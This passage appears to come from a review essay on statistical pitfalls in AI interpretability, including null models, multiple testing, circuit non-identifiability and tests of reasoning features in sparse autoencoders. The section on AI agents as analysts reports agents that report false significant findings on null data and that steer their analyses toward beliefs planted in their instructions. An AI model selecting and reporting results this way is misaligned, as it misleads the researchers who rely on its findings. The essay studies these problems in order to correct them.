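The index was higher for freshly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). This is odd, because fresh datasets of the same size should vary about as much as resampled ones. The comparisons may differ in something else, such as the amount of data, and the paraphrasing figure leaves out subject-verb agreement.

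Changing the settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the same data for the chat version of Llama and compared each circuit with the median one. On the year task, the median circuit had 28 edges. Changing both how the software combined scores across prompts and what it substituted for an edge's value produced a circuit of 10 edges. Only 3 of those were in the median circuit, for an index of 0.086. The two circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them. On the indirect-object task, one configuration's circuit shared only one edge with the six-edge median circuit (0.071). Circuits for subject-verb agreement varied less, with no index below 0.53.

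The evidence from the year task is the most convincing. On the other two tasks, all seven circuits differed from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so none explained the behaviour well, and disagreement among poor circuits is weak evidence that good ones would disagree. The index also treats all edges as equally important, so the circuits could share a stable core of important edges even when the index is low. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, a standard their average circuit does not meet.

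### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Neuroscientists have measured how much results vary when different people analyze the same data. In a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams received brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, each team answered nine yes/no questions about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* reports that every team processed the scans differently.

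*The Failure of Blobology* reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from 6% to 84%, depending on the question. On one question it was 37%, so two teams picked at random would disagree 47% of the time. Because nobody knows the right answers, the study shows how much the conclusions varied but not how many were false.

The teams' underlying results were much more alike than their answers. Each team had produced a statistical map of the brain before applying a significance threshold, and *Go Figure* points out that the maps from a large group of teams were strongly correlated. Much of the disagreement therefore arose when teams converted similar maps into yes-or-no answers.

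The same could happen in an atlas search. Two teams with nearly identical scores for 81,920 features may publish different top-twenty lists, because small differences in score decide which features are included. If both teams publish all their scores, readers can see that the results are nearly the same.

### Thousands of papers from open health data

Organizing the 70 teams in the brain-imaging study took a large effort. Researchers can now produce that many analyses without coordination, using standard software and a public dataset. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES, a large American health survey, to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. They found 341, with an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in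 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant association, nearly always with a different measure or habit, and none corrected for the tests in the other papers. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction to all 28 p-values together, and 13 remained significant.

The correction doesn't show that 13 of the associations are true and 15 are false. The 28 p-values come only from published positive results, and the largest is 0.044, so the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a target of 0.05 would have kept them all. Fifteen failed only because the Benjamini-Yekutieli limits are about 3.9 times stricter for 28 tests. A meaningful correction would also need the number of tests that found nothing, which Suchak and colleagues could not determine.

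They also found unexplained choices about which years to analyse. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, only 4 used all the available data. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. Researchers can have good reasons to leave years out, but ten two-year surveys give them 55 unbroken ranges of years to choose from before they make any other choice.

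Many of the newer papers also repeat one another. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as at least one other paper. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

Other datasets show similar signs. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) fitted a trend to the number of papers per year from 2014 to 2022 for 36 health and biomedical datasets and projected it forward. Nine datasets (five of 34 in an earlier preprint) had more papers in 2025 than the upper limit of the forecast, along with increasingly formulaic titles. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast and three times the number in 2022.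 The number of papers mentioning genomics, used for comparison, grew by a factor of 1.4.

A forecast based on nine yearly counts is rough, and some of the growth may have legitimate causes, such as new data in UK Biobank. Spick and colleagues did not check the papers individually. They suspect paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, but can't distinguish them from individuals using language models on their own.

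PLOS and Frontiers responded in 2025 by announcing that they would no longer consider papers based only on NHANES without additional research, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026). The PLOS policy covers retrospective studies of health databases in general. *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) explains that PLOS journals automatically reject these studies unless the researchers add work that validates the results, such as an experiment. It also recommends analysing all relevant factors or outcomes instead of one, and replicating the findings in other datasets.

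Nobody seems to have measured a comparable surge in interpretability papers. The closest parallel in AI is an arXiv policy described in Institut Pasteur's *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* (2025). After a rise in poor submissions that often appeared to be AI-written, the preprint server stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. That policy doesn't concern research findings.

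But an atlas offers the same conditions: free data, standard tools and a simple template for papers ("feature A tracks behaviour B in model C"). Spick and colleagues mention a radical remedy for health data that would suit an atlas well. Journals could treat simple associations in a public dataset as already available online, and therefore not worth publishing.

### AI agents as analysts

Papers show only the final analysis, not how the researcher arrived at it, but every step an AI agent takes can be recorded. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents four questions on which human researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. For each question, 20 agents received instructions that included a short paragraph stating a belief on one side, and another 20 received the opposite belief. All 40 had the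 same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten statistical models and then chose one of the 100 as its final report.

The two groups of agents reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, their average estimates differed by 0.020. In an earlier study, 42 human teams with opposing views on immigration differed by 0.028 on the same data, so the agents' gap was 72% as large as the human one. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes.

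The records show that the two groups obtained nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the choice of a final model widened the gap. Two agents with opposite beliefs found almost the same negative association in a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them, and either response would look reasonable in a paper.

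Reviewers therefore approved most of the reports they checked. A separate AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 final reports (86%), and a majority of human experts approved 31 of a sample of 40. The experts often disagreed, so their approval is a fairly weak test. They also judged summaries of the final analyses and did not see the 99 models each agent had discarded.

The effect of instructions varies between experiments. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, but ordinary or directional wording shifted the results only modestly. The size of the search may explain part of the difference, because the gap in their own experiment was close to zero until the agents had several rounds of results to choose from.

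An open-ended request can also lead agents to report false discoveries. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The rate at which agents reported a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request encourages selection, and people given the same instruction might have done no better.

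Some agents corrected their results for multiple testing, but this didn't solve the problem. The agent decides which tests to include in the correction after seeing the data, so the correction depends on the data too.

Even a full record of an agent's work is hard to check, because the agent makes many choices without mentioning them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) introduces software that reads the code from many analyses of one question and groups the choices it finds. If some agents drop missing values and others fill them in, for example, the software records a fork with two options. It links each option to the lines of code that implement it and flags "silent" decisions, which appear in the code but not in the written report.

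ForkSCOPE builds its list of forks from the code because a list written in advance can miss important ones. Balaji and colleagues cite a study of AI analysts in which about a third of 1,120 recorded items did not fit the prepared categories. At least one choice outside those categories changed the conclusion. The table of 4,680 versions also leaves out how the researcher averages a feature over tokens, which could matter as much as the choice of score.

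AI agents already experiment on model internals. For example, agents wrote the descriptions in the Qwen neuron atlas by running such experiments. No published experiment seems to have measured how often an agent that searches a feature dictionary reports a false discovery. Shuffling the tags would make this easy to test, because any feature the agent then reported would be a false discovery.

### Rerunning an agent to correct its p-value

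Nobody can make a researcher forget the data and start again, but an agent can repeat its work from the beginning. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value, here called u:

1. Software draws many random subsets of the data and runs the agent's finished code on each.
2. It sorts the subsets into those where the code gives a p-value of u or less and those where it gives a larger one.
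3. It restarts the agent, with the original instructions and no memory, on some subsets from each group, and records how often the agent chooses the same analysis again.

If the agent chooses the same analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable subsets and a share a₀ of the others, the corrected value is

corrected p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

This is the probability of a p-value of u or less, given that there is no effect and the agent chose this analysis. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at u. If an agent instead reports p = 0.03 and repeats its choice in 60% of the favourable subsets but only 25% of the others, the corrected p-value is about 0.07.

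In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false positives close to 5%. Its results on real data differed between agents. With data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search but still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was significant. With data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

The method relies on the agent to describe its own analysis accurately, and it covers only the agent's choices. If a person reads the first result, rewrites the instructions and tries again, rerunning the agent can't reproduce that step. The method also requires independent units of data, so in an atlas study, prompts made from the same template should be grouped as one unit. Rerunning an agent is also slow. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the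 computer took to run it. For a study of a language model, testing the chosen analysis once on new prompts would usually be simpler.

### Running every version

Because analysis is cheap, researchers can also run all the versions and report how much the results vary, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Miao and colleagues did this for the immigration question for about $100, using 60 agents, some of which had no stated belief. Of the 4,392 analyses that remained after review, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

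Miao and colleagues then used the set to judge published results. Their m-value is twice the share of analyses that are at least as extreme as the reported result in the same direction, so an m-value below 0.05 puts the result among the most extreme 5%. Of the results human teams reported, 13.5% were this extreme, which suggests that some teams selected what they reported.

An atlas study doesn't need agents for this, because a short program can run all the combinations. But changing the layer or width changes the claim being tested. A feature that matters in layer 14 may have no counterpart in layer 3, so finding nothing there is not a failed check. The 26 layers and 3 widths give 78 dictionaries, and each can be analyzed in 60 ways, using 4 scoring methods, 5 cut-offs and 3 prompt wordings. A claim about one dictionary should hold in most of its 60 analyses.

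To test this, the researcher counts how many of the 60 versions support the claim, then shuffles the tags within each prompt set 1,000 times and recounts after each shuffle. If the real count is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance and free choice among these versions are unlikely to explain it. A researcher who picked the dictionary after seeing the results has to count across all 4,680 versions for each shuffle, and compare the best dictionary's real count with the highest count for any dictionary in each shuffle. The model processes each prompt only once, because shuffling the tags doesn't change the activations.

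Agreement between versions is less reassuring if they all have the same flaw. If the two sets of prompts differ in length, a feature that tracks length could pass in all 60 versions. An analyst who adjusted for length might be the only one to find nothing, and the one correct analysis would then get a small m-value.

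## What a network with nothing to find also shows

In 2009, the neuroscientists Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. The scanner tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports that 16 of 8,064 voxels responded to the photographs at p < 0.001, with a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

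With that many tests, about 8 voxels should pass by chance, and false positives tend to clump because neighbouring voxels have similar signals. When Bennett and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate or the familywise error rate, no voxels remained, even with the target relaxed to 0.25. Such corrections were already standard in the software, but many researchers didn't use them. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted brain-imaging studies published in five journals in 2008 and found that between 60% and 75% had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had done so.

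*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The paper describes giving BERT random weights, running 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and correlating summaries of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p < 0.05, though correcting for multiple tests should remove them. But a simple classifier trained on the same random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than guessing, and that correction doesn't remove this result.

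### Why a random network differs from a dead fish

The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so any pattern in it was noise. A random network's activations, however, do contain information about the text. Each word enters as its own list of numbers (its embedding), and random layers scramble these lists without erasing all the differences between them. Sentences containing "awful" therefore produce different activations from sentences containing "superb", and a classifier can learn to tell them apart.

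Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Its success on a random network reflects a real relationship, which will replicate on new reviews and give smaller p-values with more data. The result becomes a false discovery only when someone concludes that the network learned to represent sentiment. The mistake is comparing the probe with guessing instead of with the same probe on a network that has learned nothing.

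### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a p-value by simulation:

1. Choose a number that measures how good the finding is, such as the probe's accuracy on new sentences, and compute it for the real network.
2. Build B null models, for example by giving the same architecture B different sets of random weights.
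3. Rerun the whole analysis on each null model, including any training, selection and tuning.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

If the real network were another draw from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 scores. Its chance of ranking first would be at most 1/(B + 1), and its chance of ranking in the top five would be at most 5/(B + 1). The added 1 in the formula counts the real network.

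With B = 20, the real network reaches significance at 0.05 only if it beats every null model, which gives p = 1/21, about 0.048. If one null model does as well, p rises to 2/21, about 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four null models do as well (5/101 is about 0.0495). The test is valid for any B, but a larger B makes it better at detecting real differences.

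This resolution is too coarse for testing every feature in a dictionary separately. With a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 features, a feature could pass only with at least 655,359 null models. As with an atlas-wide threshold, the solution is to compare the best score in the whole dictionary with the best score from each null model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this method with shuffled tags in place of random networks. Across all features, the largest difference in average activation between two sets of prompts was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005, which already accounts for the search across all features.

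### Sentiment, grammar and geography

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with this test, each with 100 null models. All three used 10-fold cross-validation, in which the probe is trained on nine tenths of the examples and scored on the remaining tenth, repeated so that each tenth is used for scoring once.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the randomly reinitialized networks. At a threshold of 0.05, that means that for each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant.

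For grammar, the probes had to identify each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves ("the" is always an article), so probes can still find it after random layers have processed the words.

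The third experiment concerned world models, the internal pictures of the world that language models may build. An earlier study found that a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names. The new experiment repeated this on Pythia-160M and measured success by R², the share of the variation in location that the probe explains. The null models kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers after them were randomized.

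The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null models. This is overwhelming evidence that training made a difference, but the difference was modest. It amounted to so many standard deviations only because the null models' scores hardly varied. Most of the "map" was already in the embeddings, perhaps because names from the same region tend to occur in similar texts.

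### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

A probe needs tagged examples, but an SAE looks for features without them, so one might expect it to find little of interest in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the usual trained model and on four altered versions:

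- One with random values for every weight, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- One with the same randomization, except that it kept the trained embeddings (and the matrix that turns the final activations back into words).
- The model's actual state before its first training step.
- A control: the trained model, but with fresh random numbers in place of a word's embedding each time the word occurred, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

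For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 features and then used the labels to judge which marked words had activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and all three randomized ones overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier results that favour SAEs. Label scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

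The features themselves differed between the random and trained networks. In the random networks, most features fired on one word or a few. For example, one feature in a randomized 6.9B model fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, though its label described people or entities with authority over something. In the trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of words, and some of these still had accurate labels. The label score did not reflect this difference because a feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe.

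Someone using an atlas can't conclude from a high average label score that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned, or that it has failed to. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

### Partly random autoencoders on a real network

The reverse experiment keeps the trained network and randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with one layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They trained three handicapped kinds of SAE:

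- With a frozen decoder, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and the SAE learns only when the feature should fire.
- With a frozen encoder, random numbers determine which texts activate a feature, and the SAE learns only the threshold and the direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but only within a fixed angle of its random starting value.

The table shows reported scores for particular settings. The reconstruction scores come from JumpReLU SAEs, and the other scores come from BatchTopK SAEs.

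| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels (guessing gives 0.50) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of features above 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at predicting a concept (guessing gives 0.50) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success at editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

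The results for the best single feature matter most for an atlas search, because the benchmark picks that feature the way a typical search does, by its difference in average activation. For example, a search for a sentiment feature would find about as good a match in a dictionary of random directions as in a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of features are bound to line up with a given concept by chance. But the frozen-decoder SAE still learns when each feature fires, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

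The soft-frozen results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. Within the limit, a soft-frozen direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that was perpendicular to it at the start. This SAE can therefore learn a good deal, so it's no surprise that it nearly matches the fully trained version. The fully frozen versions are better null models, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

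Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth (TopK) recovered 43%. The test leaves out the correlations between real features, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict against SAEs.

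### What each null model rules out

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that randomizing the network and randomizing the SAE test different explanations for an interpretable feature. The table extends this comparison to the other null models researchers use.

| Null model | What a result that beats it can't be due to |
|---|---|
| Shuffled tags on the prompts | Luck in which prompts got which tag, including luck from searching many features |
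| Fully random network | Differences between words that survive any network of this shape |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Information already in the embeddings |
| Partly random SAE | The size and flexibility of the dictionary |
| Random steering direction with realistic statistics | A general tendency of the output to change when anything pushes the activations |
| Networks trained on other tasks | General effects of training |

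No null model is always the strictest. *PhysSAE* (2026) analyses networks trained to solve differential equations and rejects shuffling as too easy a test. The quantities of interest vary smoothly in space and time, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every smooth quantity passes. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, each with its own SAE. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how models explain themselves, shuffling was a stricter test than random directions with realistic statistics. The software refitted its steering direction to the shuffled tags, which showed how large an effect the fitting procedure could produce by itself.

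Null models can also test the AI that does the interpreting. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude reads the weights of small networks and tries to work out what task each one learned. Some of the networks are untrained, and the prompt always allows "untrained / random weights" as an answer. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, it is relying on its expectations rather than the weights. AI-written feature labels could be tested the same way, by mixing in features from a random network and counting how many get a confident, meaningful label.

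Many of these checks, such as shuffling tags or training a probe, take little computing time. A random-network baseline for an atlas takes more, because each random network needs its own dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so 20 null dictionaries for one layer would take about ten days. The Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on at least eight times as much text, so matching them would take longer. But the publisher of an atlas would have to train the null dictionaries only once, and then anyone could run the same search in the real dictionary and the 20 null ones.

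*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still calls beating a random network "a low bar". Training changes nearly every weight, so with enough data almost any measurement will differ between a trained network and a random one. For example, a feature labeled "sycophancy" might really respond to exclamation marks. A trained network may well represent exclamation marks more cleanly than random networks do, so the feature could beat all 100 null models even though its label is wrong. The test rules out the possibility that the network learned nothing relevant, but the network may have learned something other than what the label describes.

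### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the particular prompts, random seed or settings, or the researcher didn't correct for multiple tests. The salmon belongs here.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This may be what happened with the GPT-2 and Llama circuits that gave a different answer from the full model on most prompts.
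- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** a probe shows that sentiment can be read from BERT's activations, and the researcher reports that BERT computes sentiment.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models catch many mismatches. Neither helps much with non-identifiability, because the rival explanations can all outperform the null models, and more of the same data would not distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four problems.

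It includes a small example of a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting parts to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. It does if the researcher leaves only A, only B, or both unchanged, so three circuits pass the test. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

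In a different experiment, the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, and the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result. It was easy to see which experiments would distinguish these circuits, but in a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would reveal them.

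Language models do have such backups. Researchers have removed components that seemed important and found that others compensated, which they call the hydra effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how common such ties are, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543.

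They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To check a match, they changed an intermediate step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then compared the outputs. This test is more demanding than checking whether a circuit gives the right answers, yet 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

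Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches grew from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. When the networks had to learn several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

It is hard to know what this implies for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can easily get them all right, and the count treats two circuits as competing explanations even if they differ by a single connection. A language model has to perform many tasks with the same parts, which may rule out many explanations, but it is also far larger and so has many more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues also tested a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid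 circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

Researchers should report all the explanations that fit, or at least say that there are several, much as geneticists report a locus. After the switching-off test on the network with two copies of X, they should report that either A or B is enough.

An earlier paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), proposed formal tests for single circuits. They test whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits tested, those that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to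 varying degrees. The tests can identify a bad circuit, but they weren't designed to show whether a good one has equally good alternatives.

### Would better methods be enough?

Some researchers think these failures come from particular methods and that better methods will fix them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far have been statistical ones, though not described that way, such as limiting how complex a probe can be and comparing results with random baselines. The tests on artificial activations support both sides. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types of SAE recovered almost none, so the choice of method mattered a great deal. But Korznikov and colleagues could see this only because they knew the true directions. Otherwise, most people would have considered the other SAEs' results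 reasonable, since they reconstructed about 67% of the variance.

Non-identifiability is still a problem if, as a realist might object, the network runs one particular algorithm whether or not the evidence shows which. It matters even more to researchers who want to find that algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out. Others would choose the simplest explanation, or the one with other virtues that scientists value. This helps in many cases, but it can't decide between A and B in the example, because they are equally simple and play identical roles.

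There are also two more modest views of what an explanation is for. One treats explanations as descriptive statistics, which summarize what a network does without identifying the cause. This is enough for a claim such as "this feature fires on legal text", but "this feature makes the model refuse" is a causal claim and has to be tested with an intervention. The other view judges explanations by their usefulness, for instance in steering a model. On this view, a useful result can stand even if its explanation is wrong, but it still has to be compared with a baseline. If a random push of the same size steers the model equally well, the result can't be credited to the feature.

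*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses. Most atlas searches are exploratory, so a researcher can reasonably skip the null models while browsing. They become necessary when a paper reports a feature from the search as a finding.

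## When a real correlation supports a false claim

Language models that work through a problem in writing often write "Wait" just before they correct themselves. Suppose a researcher looks for reasoning features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary web text, and a feature that fires on "Wait" ranks near the top. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary feature of this kind to explain how such searches go wrong. The correlation is real, survives any correction for multiple tests and holds up on new texts, but the researcher can still be wrong to conclude that the feature represents reasoning.

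### Four claims about one feature

The researcher could make any of four claims about the "Wait" feature, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature fires more on worked solutions than on web text | The same comparison on new texts |
| Its label, "reconsidering a step", is right | Texts that say "wait" without reconsidering anything, and texts that reconsider without saying "wait" |
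| Changing the feature changes the output | Ablation or steering, compared with equally large changes in other directions |
| The model uses this feature to reconsider its work | An account of what sets the feature off and what reads it, with tests of other routes to the same result |

A correction for multiple tests applies to one null hypothesis at a time. For the first claim, the null hypothesis is that the feature fires equally on both kinds of text. Even a p-value of 1 in a billion against that hypothesis does not establish what would happen if someone removed the feature.

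A feature with an accurate label may have no effect on the output, and steering may work even if the label is wrong. If the researcher increases the activation of the "Wait" feature, the model will probably write "Wait" more often. It may then recheck its work, because that is what usually follows the word in its training text. Steering would therefore work even if the feature represented only the word. The researcher could test this by inserting "Wait" into the model's reply without changing the activations. If the model reconsiders just as often, the written word is enough to explain the effect.

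### The search for reasoning features

Ma and colleagues tested whether the features that these searches find are genuine reasoning features. To qualify, a feature had to fire much more on reasoning than on other text, not fire on other text that borrows phrases from reasoning, and keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning. The three-stage study covered six open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama families, in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

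1. **Contrast.** Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from a collection of web text, and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. One reasoning dataset contained hard mathematics problems and the other contained general questions. For every feature, they took its highest activation in each text and computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The 100 features with the largest d became the candidates.

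2. **Token injection.** For each candidate, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several ways of doing this, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding a short phrase.

3. **Counterexamples.** Some candidates did not respond to the inserted words. Google's Gemini 3 Pro studied up to 20 of these in each combination, guessed what each feature detects, and wrote two kinds of text to prove the reasoning label wrong. One kind had the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted if the feature reached half its highest activation on the reasoning samples. The other reworded passages of reasoning that had activated the feature strongly, and counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature.

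In the three main models, the average d of the 100 candidates ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, depending on the layer and dataset. With 1,000 texts in each set, even a d of 0.675 gives a test statistic of about 15. The p-value is far below 1 in a billion, so a typical candidate would have remained significant after a correction for searching a whole atlas.

The injected words activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. The three main models had 1,400 candidates across 14 combinations, though some may be the same feature found with both datasets. Of the 1,400, 614 (44%) showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and 364 showed no meaningful effect. Gemini analyzed 248 of the 364, and none met the criteria for genuine reasoning. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "The problem asks", whether or not reasoning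 followed.

The 44% is stronger evidence than the 45% to 90%. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any type of injection, and they counted increases as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. A feature that did track reconsidering might also respond a little to "wait", since the word is usually a sign of reconsidering.

The result of zero out of 248 is striking, but the test is hard to pass. Gemini had many attempts at each feature and also made the final classification. A useful control would run the same procedure on features with well-established meanings, such as one for French text, and count how many pass. The condition about rewording is especially strict if reasoning is split among many features, because a new wording may deactivate one and activate another. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one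 feature could mix a verbal cue with something deeper. Their contrast between mathematics solutions and web text was also loose, because the two differ in topic as well as in reasoning. Comparing the solutions with short answers to the same problems might have produced better candidates.

The study gives good reason to distrust the label "reasoning" on a feature found only by contrastive methods. It provides much less evidence about whether SAEs capture reasoning in some other form.

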